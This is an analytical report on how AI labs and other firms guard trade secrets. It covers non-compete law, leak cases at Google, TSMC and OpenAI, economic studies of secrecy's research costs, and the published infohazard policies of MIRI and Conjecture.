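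California Legislature's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023) argues that non-competes hold down wages, hiring and innovation, and that California's economy has benefited from the freedom to change jobs. The legislators were defending their own policy, so this is not a neutral review of the evidence. They also complained that employers kept asking Californian staff to sign clauses that were plainly void. The law makes such clauses unenforceable wherever the employee signed them, so a lab cannot avoid the rule by having people sign in another state. It also lets employees sue a company that tries to impose one.

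California's courts have also consistently rejected inevitable disclosure, according to Mondaq's *How Far Can Employers Go To Protect Their Trade Secrets*. The main state case, from 2002, resembled PepsiCo's. WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law* describes a sales executive at the lock manufacturer Schlage who accepted a job with a competitor, then attended key Schlage meetings before telling anyone he was leaving. He too had signed only a confidentiality agreement. The court refused to restrain him because it found no evidence that he had improperly used or revealed a secret.

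A Californian lab can still hold former employees to their confidentiality agreements, sue them if it has evidence of actual or threatened misappropriation, and report thefts to prosecutors. It can also stop sharing secrets with employees who announce that they are leaving, although they can easily delay the announcement, as the Schlage executive did. But it cannot make employees wait before joining a rival. Anyone it tells about an insight could lawfully start work at one the following week, which is a strong reason to limit how many people it tells.

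### How long industrial secrets last

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, which he presented as the first systematic study of the question. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally reached them within about a year.

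Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, however they got it, so his figures include information obtained lawfully, such as by taking a product apart. Firms also could not report leaks they never discovered, which would make secrets seem to last longer than they do. But an average across 100 firms is weak evidence of how long each firm's few most carefully guarded secrets lasted, and those may have lasted longer.

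No later study seems to have repeated his measurement directly. The closest is *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006), which measured how long researchers took to cite earlier work. The most common delay was 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. Scientific papers are already public, and a citation appears only after someone has read the work, built on it and published the result, so these longer figures don't show that industry has become better at keeping secrets.

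It is hard to know how far a survey of 1980s industry applies to software. Rivals could buy a manufacturer's product and take it apart, but people who use an AI model on a lab's servers see only its answers. A training method is more like a process that stays inside a factory, and Mansfield's figure of about a year covers processes too. Some insights probably leak sooner, because they are small enough to explain in conversation and researchers in California can change employers freely. A year is a reasonable first guess for an insight that many employees know, but the true figure could easily be a few months or several years.

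Even if secrets leaked no faster in AI than in other industries, a leak could do more damage. A chipmaker that learns of a new process may need years to build it into a factory, but a lab with enough computing power can start testing a new training method almost at once. If ordinary progress makes training about three times as efficient each year, a rival would need about 2.1 years to match an insight that makes training ten times as efficient (3^2.1 ≈ 10). If the rival learned the method after one year, it would catch up in less than half that time.

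### Waymo v. Uber

Anthony Levandowski led the Google team that built LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, for self-driving cars. He resigned without notice on 27 January 2016. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleged in *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2019) that he had spent his last months at Google downloading circuit-board designs, testing instructions and other files while he was involved with two competing companies. Gizmodo puts the total at 14,000 files. Uber later agreed to buy one of the companies and hire him.

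Google's self-driving project, by then a separate company called Waymo, sued Uber in February 2017, more than a year after Levandowski left. Waymo said a supplier had mistakenly copied it on an email with drawings of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's own. Records of Levandowski's downloads showed what he had taken, but nobody had stopped him at the time.

Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, received Uber shares worth $245 million, while Uber and Levandowski maintained that the secrets had never reached Uber's servers or its cars. William Alsup, the judge in the civil case, had recommended a criminal investigation, which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette calls unusual. Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts, and he pleaded guilty to one. He admitted taking an internal progress report, intending to use it to benefit himself and Uber.

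In August 2020, Judge Alsup sentenced Levandowski, a former Uber executive, to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). Alsup called the offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". He let Levandowski delay prison because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

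Access limits could not have kept the main LiDAR designs from the man in charge of LiDAR. Like Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, he had a job that required most of the secrets he could have betrayed, but he did not need thousands of files on a personal laptop. A cap on bulk downloads, or an alarm that somebody investigated the same day, might have stopped him from taking the files, though he would still have known the designs. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2020) concluded that companies have to monitor their own systems even when prosecutors are more willing to bring cases.

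### The leak at TSMC

In 2025, TSMC, the world's main producer of advanced AI chips, detected through its own monitoring a leak that had gone on for almost two years. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, whose Japanese parent company supplies TSMC with manufacturing equipment. He wanted to know how etching machines performed in TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced, so that his new employer could improve its own machines and win more orders.

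*台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, says that from August 2023 he asked two former colleagues, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open internal files on their work laptops, then photographed the screens with his phone. Early in the investigation, TechNode (2025) reported that he had taken more than 700 photographs and that the employees had exploited weaknesses in remote working. A third TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database, so he logged in with an unsuspecting colleague's account and photographed files there from May 2024 to June 2025.

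TSMC's monitoring flagged "abnormal access" to confidential files, and the company filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025 (Bruyas, 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*). TSMC credited its "comprehensive and robust monitoring mechanisms" with catching the problem early (The Standard, *TSMC cracks down on potential trade secret breach initiates legal action*). That overstates how early TSMC caught it, given when the photography began. The monitoring may also have missed Chen Wei-chieh, since prosecutors credited Chen Li-ming with identifying him as an accomplice.

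In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Wu and Ko got shorter terms partly because they had confessed and TSMC had forgiven them. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) adds that a Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee received a suspended sentence for destroying evidence. The court also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million, about $4.8 million, but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay the same total to TSMC and the treasury. On 30 July 2026 Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals, making their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

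Stricter access limits would have helped only partly. Wu and Ko opened the files through their own accounts, so tighter limits would have protected only the files they didn't need for their jobs. Chen Wei-chieh used a borrowed password to get around a limit that was already in place. A login that also required a physical key or a fingerprint would have made this much harder. Photographing a screen defeats any control that only prevents copying, because the system records that an employee opened a file but not who else is looking at the screen. A ban on phones near sensitive screens works in a secure room but is almost impossible to enforce in an employee's home.

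TSMC's monitoring detected the leak only because the thieves wanted documents. If Chen Li-ming had needed just one idea that Wu could explain in conversation, there might have been no unusual access to detect.

It is harder to judge whether the prospect of prison deters people. *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Lai and Chan, 2026) reports the judge's view that Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance". An employee who asks old colleagues for help with a sales bid may not see it as a national security crime, and could easily assume that warnings about foreign spies don't apply to him. These were the first convictions under Taiwan's 2022 law on core technologies, so the defendants had no earlier sentences to deter them. The ten-year term may deter others more effectively. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national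 core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged four more former TSMC employees in July 2026 with stealing secrets intended for China.

### What the law cannot do

Courts mostly act after a secret has leaked, and criminal cases can take years. Levandowski was sentenced four and a half years after he left Google, and the final ruling in the TSMC case came almost three years after the first photographs. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve 27-fold in three years, so a criminal court would often be ruling on an insight that labs had long since replaced. Civil courts can move faster. PepsiCo won a temporary order on the day it sued, and although the judge withdrew it two days later, the company had a longer one within a month. Such an order can keep someone out of a job, but it cannot undo the leak if he has already explained the method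 to his new colleagues.

Compensation also goes to the owner of the secret, which makes sense when the harm is lost sales, as it largely was for Waymo. But if a leaked insight helps someone build a weapon, paying the lab won't help most of the victims.

Trade secret law is also harder to enforce against foreign recipients. US law covers theft on behalf of foreign governments, but a court needs a defendant it can arrest or property it can seize. Taiwan's court could punish Tokyo Electron's subsidiary because it operated in Taiwan, and the subsidiary had a strong reason to settle because TSMC was an important customer. TSMC also said that its secrets had gone no further than the subsidiary and Tokyo Electron. A laboratory protected by a hostile government would have little reason to cooperate, and a fine would not stop it from using an algorithm.

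The law also leaves employees free to use much of what they have learned. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but personal skills, talents and abilities cannot. The exact settings of a secret training recipe would be protected. A researcher's improved sense of which experiments are worth running probably would not be, even if it came from months of working with that recipe. At a new lab, that sense could lead the researcher back to the same insight without deliberately using the old settings, and the former employer would struggle to prove that the researcher had not discovered it independently.

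## What secrecy costs research

Many participants in the Manhattan Project thought they had lost time because of secrecy, but none of them measured how much. Economists have since used data on patents, scientific papers and job offers to estimate similar losses. Their studies cover other fields and periods, and measure secrecy between organisations or countries more than between colleagues.

### Inventions sealed during the Second World War

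From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports about 11,200 of these orders, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Applicants could not appeal, and from 1941 they risked two years in prison for disclosing the invention.

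The rules made secrecy easier to impose than to lift. A reviewer from any one of four agencies could order a patent application kept secret, but all four agencies had to agree to release it, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that reviewers naturally tended to "play it safe" and leave an order in force. The Patent Office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on a single day, 30 November 1945.

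Gross tested whether secrecy had reduced follow-on invention by counting how often later patents cited the sealed ones. Patent examiners added most of these citations, so a citation shows that a later invention was closely related, but not that its inventor had read the earlier patent. Officials had picked out the more important inventions to seal, so simply comparing sealed patents with others would have misled him. Sealed patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year.

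Gross relied on the secrecy orders having ended together. A patent application sealed in 1940 could stay secret for years, but one sealed in 1945 stayed secret for less than a year. If secrecy harms follow-on work, the sealed patents from 1940 should have fewer citations than those from 1945, after adjusting for the difference between unsealed patents from the same two years. Gross left out the atomic bomb patents, which mostly stayed secret after the war.

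Gross found no clear difference across all patents. But among applicants who were not contractors of the government's wartime research agency, sealed patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited at least once than those from 1940. The average for all these applicants' patents was 86 per cent, so the difference is about 15 per cent in relative terms. The gap appeared in citations from patents filed three or four years after the sealed ones and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on work but did not permanently prevent it. Gross detected no effect on whether a patent became heavily cited.

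He detected no loss of citations to the contractors' sealed patents. Contractors could ask permission to share a sealed invention, especially with military suppliers, so controlled sharing may have prevented a loss. But they also had a government customer and contacts throughout war research, either of which could explain the result.

Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Gross examined how firms' patenting changed from before the war to after it, depending on the share of their wartime applications that officials had sealed. After adjusting for pre-war patenting, a firm with all its applications in a field sealed was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none sealed. Among firms without government research contracts, the gap was 40 points. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms.

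Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks a real fall in research is more likely, because he would expect mainly large firms to switch to trade secrets. If he is right, a few years of secrecy pushed some firms out of a field for more than a decade. A research team in a frontier lab might likewise move to a topic that is unlikely to be restricted, and stay there after the restriction on its old topic ends.

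Sealed inventions were also slow to reach customers. Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition, but almost none of those from sealed patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. The evidence comes from one company, and other firms may have sold substitutes in the meantime.

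The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. Gross tracked 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents in books and in the text of other patents. Until 1945, the words from sealed patents spread no faster than the rest. After that, their use jumped. Other wartime security rules probably helped keep the inventions out of print too. The test cannot detect espionage, because a spy like Klaus Fuchs has no reason to publish what he steals.

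Nobody knows how much the programme reduced American invention overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the total loss may have been small, but Gross had no comparable unaffected fields to test this against.

### Losing access to the best work

The First World War cut scientists off from each other much more abruptly. Journals from enemy countries arrived late, organisers cancelled conferences or invited only one side, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 to see how the isolation affected their work.

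After war broke out in 1914, the share of scientists' citations that went to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 per cent relative to research from home. Citations to older enemy research did not fall in the same way. Scientists withholding credit out of hostility would presumably have stopped citing the older work too, so it seems more likely that scientists did not know about the new work.

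Iaria and colleagues estimated the effect on output by comparing fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that had not. Before the war, American biochemists relied heavily on German research, and 32 per cent of their citations to the most important research went to work from what became the enemy side, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by 33 per cent relative to the biologists'. For Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on enemy research, the estimated loss was 55 per cent relative to a field that used only its own country's best work.

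Scientists lost the most when they were cut off from the best research. The estimated loss was at least twice as large for those who had relied on the most-cited 1 per cent of enemy papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. In fields like American biochemistry, a scientist's yearly chance of writing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination had been about 1 in 1,000 before the war, and the estimated drop was as large as that entire chance. This estimate is imprecise because such papers are so rare, but it fits the broader pattern.

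A frontier lab would normally restrict its most valuable insights, which are the closest equivalent to that top 1 per cent. It should also expect its best researchers to lose the most. Iaria and colleagues found that the output of scientists with above-average records fell 5 to 15 times as much as other scientists' output. These are absolute figures, so part of the gap reflects how much more the stronger scientists had been publishing.

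Iaria and colleagues tested in several ways whether the war itself could explain their results, and the results held up each time. They left out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, allowed for war deaths in each country, and checked over 6,500 obituaries to see whether the affected scientists had died in unusual numbers. They also looked at the United States alone, where no fighting took place.

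The comparison with scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own side is weaker evidence. These scientists seemed to lose about half as much, but the data are too noisy to show clearly that the two groups differed. The war stopped letters, visits and joint work as well as journals. The 33 per cent figure therefore reflects the loss of nearly all contact with a leading scientific country, and hiding one insight from some colleagues should normally do much less harm.

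### Careers, pay and morale

Secrecy can also make researchers work less hard, because they build their careers on work that others can see. Some evidence comes from the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets American employers delay an employee's move to a rival. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) studied 353,889 inventors between 1976 and 2003, when courts in Illinois, New York, Washington, Utah and Iowa adopted the doctrine. It compared inventors' records before and after their state's ruling with the records of inventors in unaffected states.

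Inventors' output, measured by patents obtained, with extra weight for those often cited, fell by 4 to 6 per cent two to four years after a court adopted the doctrine. It did not change significantly where courts rejected the doctrine. The most straightforward comparison, between Illinois and seven other Midwestern states, gave a fall of 7 per cent. A comparison of whole states suggested a fall of about 25 per cent, but that figure is not reliable because states that rejected the doctrine showed an equally large fall in the same analysis.

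Patents are an awkward measure here because a firm with stronger protection for its secrets may keep more inventions secret instead of patenting them, even if its staff invent as much as before. Contigiani and colleagues therefore looked separately at products with few components, such as chemicals, where one patent can protect the whole product and firms have little reason to switch to secrecy. Patents on these products received about 5 per cent fewer citations on average after a court adopted the doctrine. There was no such fall for products with many components, including computers and electronics. The evidence of a real decline is therefore weakest in the industries most like AI.

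Contigiani and colleagues found no support for the usual explanation of such a decline, that ideas stop circulating when people stay put, since inventors went on combining technologies in ways as unusual as before. Instead, inventors' patents became useful across a wider range of fields, as one would expect if they were trying to impress employers in other industries, where the doctrine would not stop them from taking a job. The study could not test this conclusively, but it suggests that people put less effort into work that cannot help them get a better job. Although California courts reject the doctrine, a compartment could weaken the same incentive at a frontier lab, because someone who spends a year on a secret method has little to show the next employer.

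Researchers also seem willing to accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had several job offers. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to receive both more money and more freedom, which hides any trade-off between the two when different people are compared. On average, firms that let their researchers publish offered about 25 per cent less pay. The pattern remained when he left out university jobs.

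Stern's sample was small, and he studied biologists in the 1990s. Permission to publish may also have come with other attractions, such as the freedom to choose projects. On the other hand, firms that take part in open science may become more productive and pay their staff more as a result, which would make the pay that scientists give up to publish look smaller than it is. The estimate roughly indicates how much extra pay scientists want for accepting secrecy, but it does not show whether those who accept it work less well or resign sooner.

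Scientists also vary widely around the average. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists on how much extra pay they would want for an industrial research job that restricted publishing. Some would have given up publishing without extra pay. More capable and better-trained scientists wanted more. Those who valued publishing mainly for their careers wanted less than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge, perhaps because money is a better substitute for career benefits than for contributing to science.

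These surveys suggest that Leo Szilard was right to want extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing. A lab that already restricts publishing presumably includes much of this extra pay in its salaries. It could limit the rest by staffing its most secret projects with people who don't mind secrecy, though it might then lose some of its best candidates. A compartment also reduces the recognition researchers get from colleagues in the same building, and none of these surveys estimated how much extra pay would make up for that.

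### The lack of evidence on AI researchers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how secrecy or publication limits affect AI researchers' output or willingness to stay. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites findings that 70 per cent of new PhDs go straight into industry and that AI research, especially in companies, is concentrating on fewer tasks and methods. Secrecy may contribute to this narrowing, but so may commercial priorities.

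Some proposals are much stricter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that high-risk organisations submit results to an outside authority before publication, and that high-risk researchers work in secure compartmented facilities. These rules are meant to stop people from secretly doing research that governments have restricted. Slower research is a disadvantage for a lab that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but it may be part of the benefit if the danger is that AI development outpaces safety work.

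### Secrecy between colleagues

The wartime studies measured barriers between organisations or countries. Unlike compartments inside a lab, these barriers let people on the same side talk freely to one another. Gross found that sealing a patent had no effect on how often its owner's later patents cited it, so firms apparently kept building on their own secrets. American biochemists who lost touch with Germany still had each other's work, which had supplied 56 per cent of their most important citations.

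Hiding the same amount of knowledge therefore probably harms research more per excluded person inside a lab than these studies suggest. Most outside firms would never have used a particular sealed patent, but a lab's researchers often work on the same models and run into the same problems. They are more likely to need the hidden method, to repeat an experiment that has already failed, or to be able to spot a mistake in the method if they were shown it. The unsafe storage at Oak Ridge shows how serious an unnoticed mistake can be.

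Other differences reduce the harm. A lab can hide one technique and share everything else, whereas the war cut biochemists off from almost all new German work. A lab can also give another person access the same day, while wartime applicants had no right to appeal. Gross's results suggest that short periods of secrecy do less harm than long ones, and possibly that permission to share can prevent much of the harm. A narrow, temporary compartment could therefore do little harm to a lab's research, though a broad one might do more than any of these estimates indicate.

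No study seems to measure this cost directly. Borpujari's *Adaptive Secrecy in the Making of the Atomic Bomb* (2026), which works towards a "process view" of secretive innovation, may be the closest in subject. Even a modest slowdown would matter. If compartments reduced the pace of research by a tenth, a lab would lose about five weeks of progress a year.

A frontier lab could study how secrecy affects its research better than outside economists can, because it records who may open each code repository and how its experiments turn out. It could count how often teams outside a compartment repeated experiments that people inside had already run, and measure how long those teams took to solve problems that people inside had already solved. Someone with access to the work both inside and outside the compartment would have to make these comparisons.

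## How AI organisations guard their insights

Two small safety groups, MIRI and Conjecture, withheld results because they feared speeding up AI, and both published their rules and reasons. Frontier labs guard their insights mostly to protect a commercial lead. They say little about which employees may know what, so the evidence about their practices comes largely from press reports, court cases and remarks by employees.

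### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers online before any review. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous research.

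MIRI was looking for theoretical foundations for AI systems that people could reliably aim at chosen goals. In *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), explained that such work might also help others build more capable systems. For example, interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the error stays known. It makes computing more reliable but no faster, and a result like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, although an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Because nobody could tell in advance which kind of result MIRI's work would produce, Soares wrote, MIRI chose to delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

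Soares also thought that secrecy would help people think. Researchers who expected to publish shied away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy restricted publication partly to make sharing inside the institute easier, since researchers could discuss ideas with colleagues first and judge the danger later, before telling outsiders. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own impressions.

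He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess recruits, get less feedback from visitors and outside researchers, and give donors less to judge it by. He still predicted that research would speed up overall.

MIRI's recruitment did not collapse under its secrecy policy. In *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI reported three more research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and expected to reach six to eight hires by the end of 2019. The policy was then only about six months old, and MIRI was also putting more effort into recruiting, so it may still have lost some candidates because of the secrecy.

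MIRI also continued to attract funding. According to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the institute had received about $6.4 million that year, though more than two-thirds came from one funder, Open Philanthropy. A secretive group may have to rely on a few donors who know it well. A commenter on *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser* complained that withholding most of the work might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money but was a poor way to raise it from the public. A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the reason the institute published no full list of outputs and budgets.

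In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he did not mention secrecy. Speculative research often fails when done openly too, so the failure is weak evidence against the secrecy policy, but MIRI plainly did not get the speed-up that Soares had predicted. Outsiders also learned little from the research. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI has tried. By the time of its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the institute was turning towards policy and public communication.

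*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes how secrecy worked in the MIRI team where Kwa spent a year from September 2022. Soares, who mentored the team, would not explain most of his own ideas because they were too close to methods for building more capable AI. The team needed his approval to share what he did tell them with outsiders, but could share its own ideas as it saw fit.

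This rule was very hard to follow because the purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing an idea, the team would have had to work out which earlier ideas it came from and which of those were Soares's. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything. When they finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at another safety organisation, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa blames the project's difficulties on the team's inexperience and Soares's unusual methods as well as on secrecy.

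Kwa would have preferred to work openly until the results became impressive, and then go private. That makes sense if progress comes in small steps, as he expected, but it gives no protection if one afternoon's experiment produces a complete insight.

### Conjecture's access lists

Conjecture, a small AI company founded in 2021, wrote more detailed rules in its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers information that would speed up the development of very capable AI, such as code or a technique that trains models faster. It also covers Conjecture's use of, or interest in using, a published technique for this purpose, because revealing this would draw attention to the technique.

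| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Everyone on the project and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as a partner organisation | Everyone on the project agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing further, and the company assumes it cannot take the information back |

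Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Each restricted project had a document listing the people who knew about it and any facts they could repeat more widely. To add someone, a member first asked the project leader and then told everyone else on the list, who could object. Leahy settled disputes and could veto even a unanimous choice. When a project became secret, people who already knew about it but would not work on it went on a separate list, since they could still leak it.

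Members were to share secrets by talking and to avoid writing them down where possible. That leaves fewer documents to steal, but also fewer records for investigating a leak.

A longer version, Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, gives the arithmetic behind the lists. If each person has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that 30 people all keep it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. With 99 per cent reliability it is 74 per cent, and with 90 per cent only 4 per cent. Conjecture chose these percentages for illustration. The calculation treats each person's behaviour as independent, whereas one bad habit in a team, such as discussing work in a café, can expose everyone's secrets at once. Still, it shows how quickly the chance of keeping a secret falls as more people know it. Even at 99 per cent reliability, a thousand people would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

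Conjecture restricted whole projects where it could, because people can keep track of a few secrets more easily than a hundred. It accepted that this would hide some harmless work. It also recognised that researchers benefit from asking many colleagues about their work and that secrecy can lead teams to duplicate each other's projects. The rules were meant to prevent accidental leaks more than to stop spies. A spy's best target would have been Leahy, who alone had access to everything.

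The company planned to discuss the policy with all its staff every quarter, but it does not seem to have published the conclusions. The policy is therefore useful as a worked-out design, but there is no evidence that it prevented leaks or that its drawbacks were tolerable. It was also written for a company of a few dozen people who could all know the coordinator personally.

### What is known about the frontier labs

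In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalls that there was still room for research without a commercial use even as the business grew. He thinks it would probably be harder to stay insulated from commercial pressure now.

Google DeepMind has tightened its control over publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, from interviews with current and former staff, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to persuade more colleagues before publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now, and a former researcher called being unable to publish a career killer. DeepMind told the newspaper that its policy updates would preserve its teams' ability to publish. This does not show that DeepMind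 limits what its researchers may tell each other.

OpenAI limits what employees can share with each other, according to a July 2025 Financial Times report based on unnamed people close to the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes the practice, known as "information tenting", in which employees could discuss a project only with colleagues who had been given access to it. One such project was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry. The restrictions caused friction at first because people had access to either everything or nothing, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The company later began to give people access to only the parts they needed.

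The newspaper's sources said OpenAI sped up its security changes after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI said it was investing in security generally and not responding to any one incident. The dates partly support this account, since o1 came out in September 2024 and the tent around it must have existed before DeepSeek's model appeared.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar system in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the company told people about a given "compute multiplier", a technique that makes training more efficient, only if they needed to know. Very few people could therefore leak all the techniques, although more could leak one. This is the clearest public statement by a frontier lab that it compartmentalizes algorithmic insights, but it is an executive's brief summary, and Amodei declined to give details that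 might help an adversary.

According to a statement from several years ago, quoted in the forum thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public*, Anthropic decides case by case whether to publish. It compares the expected benefit for safety with the risk of speeding up AI, and sends difficult cases to a formal review.

These companies seem to compartmentalise information fairly loosely. *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post from the safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that an ordinary technical employee knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the post with Anders, adds that he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. These are Shlegeris's impressions, though he talks to lab employees regularly.

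The clearest changes in 2026 concern files and official secrets. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay, cites a February report from Anthropic that describes controls on which programs may run on the company's computers and how much data may leave its network. Both controls make model weights harder to copy, but a limit on large transfers would not stop a method that fits in a short message. According to the essay, frontier labs could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders but not the best-resourced states. The essay suggests that labs keep an inventory of their proprietary algorithms as well as their internal models, to decide which need more protection. The strictest access rules reported this year cover the cryptographic findings at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the US government is involved.

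### How insights have got out

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and read a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The case shows that protecting model weights does little to protect insights that employees discuss in a chat forum.

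Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He says the stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the real motive was political. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

The best-documented theft took place at Google. According to US prosecutors, Linwei Ding, a software engineer, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, while he was involved with two technology companies in China. He pasted the contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google discovered the uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after they began.

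In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the documents could not be secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected this, but a company that lets so many people see its methods exposes itself to that argument. Most of what Ding took concerned the chips, networks and software of Google's AI data centres. It included valuable know-how about running large training jobs but no new way to train a model, so the case is better evidence of how easily an employee can remove documents than of how rivals acquire algorithmic insights.

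Some disputes between American companies concern the algorithms more directly. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of copying confidential files about its Grok models. The following month it also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away several employees to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had made allegations about its former employees but had not adequately alleged that OpenAI told them to take secrets or used any. A company can usually find out from its own logs what a departing employee downloaded, but not what the new employer did with it.

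Rivals can also hire the people who know an organisation's insights. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Californian law leaves Meta free to hire its rivals' staff. A year earlier, Aschenbrenner had warned that a Chinese lab could make an offer on that scale to someone who knew every secret.

TechSpot reported that on 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. That is only partly reassuring, because a hidden microphone would be more useful for learning insights that people discuss aloud than for stealing weights. It would also leave no trace in file-access logs.

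Companies have also let information out by accident. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists two lapses at Anthropic in March 2026, when a badly configured publishing system revealed an unannounced model and the company mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. That code shows how Anthropic gets useful work out of a finished model, so it is closer to an inference insight than to a training method. Authorising fewer people would not have prevented either mistake.

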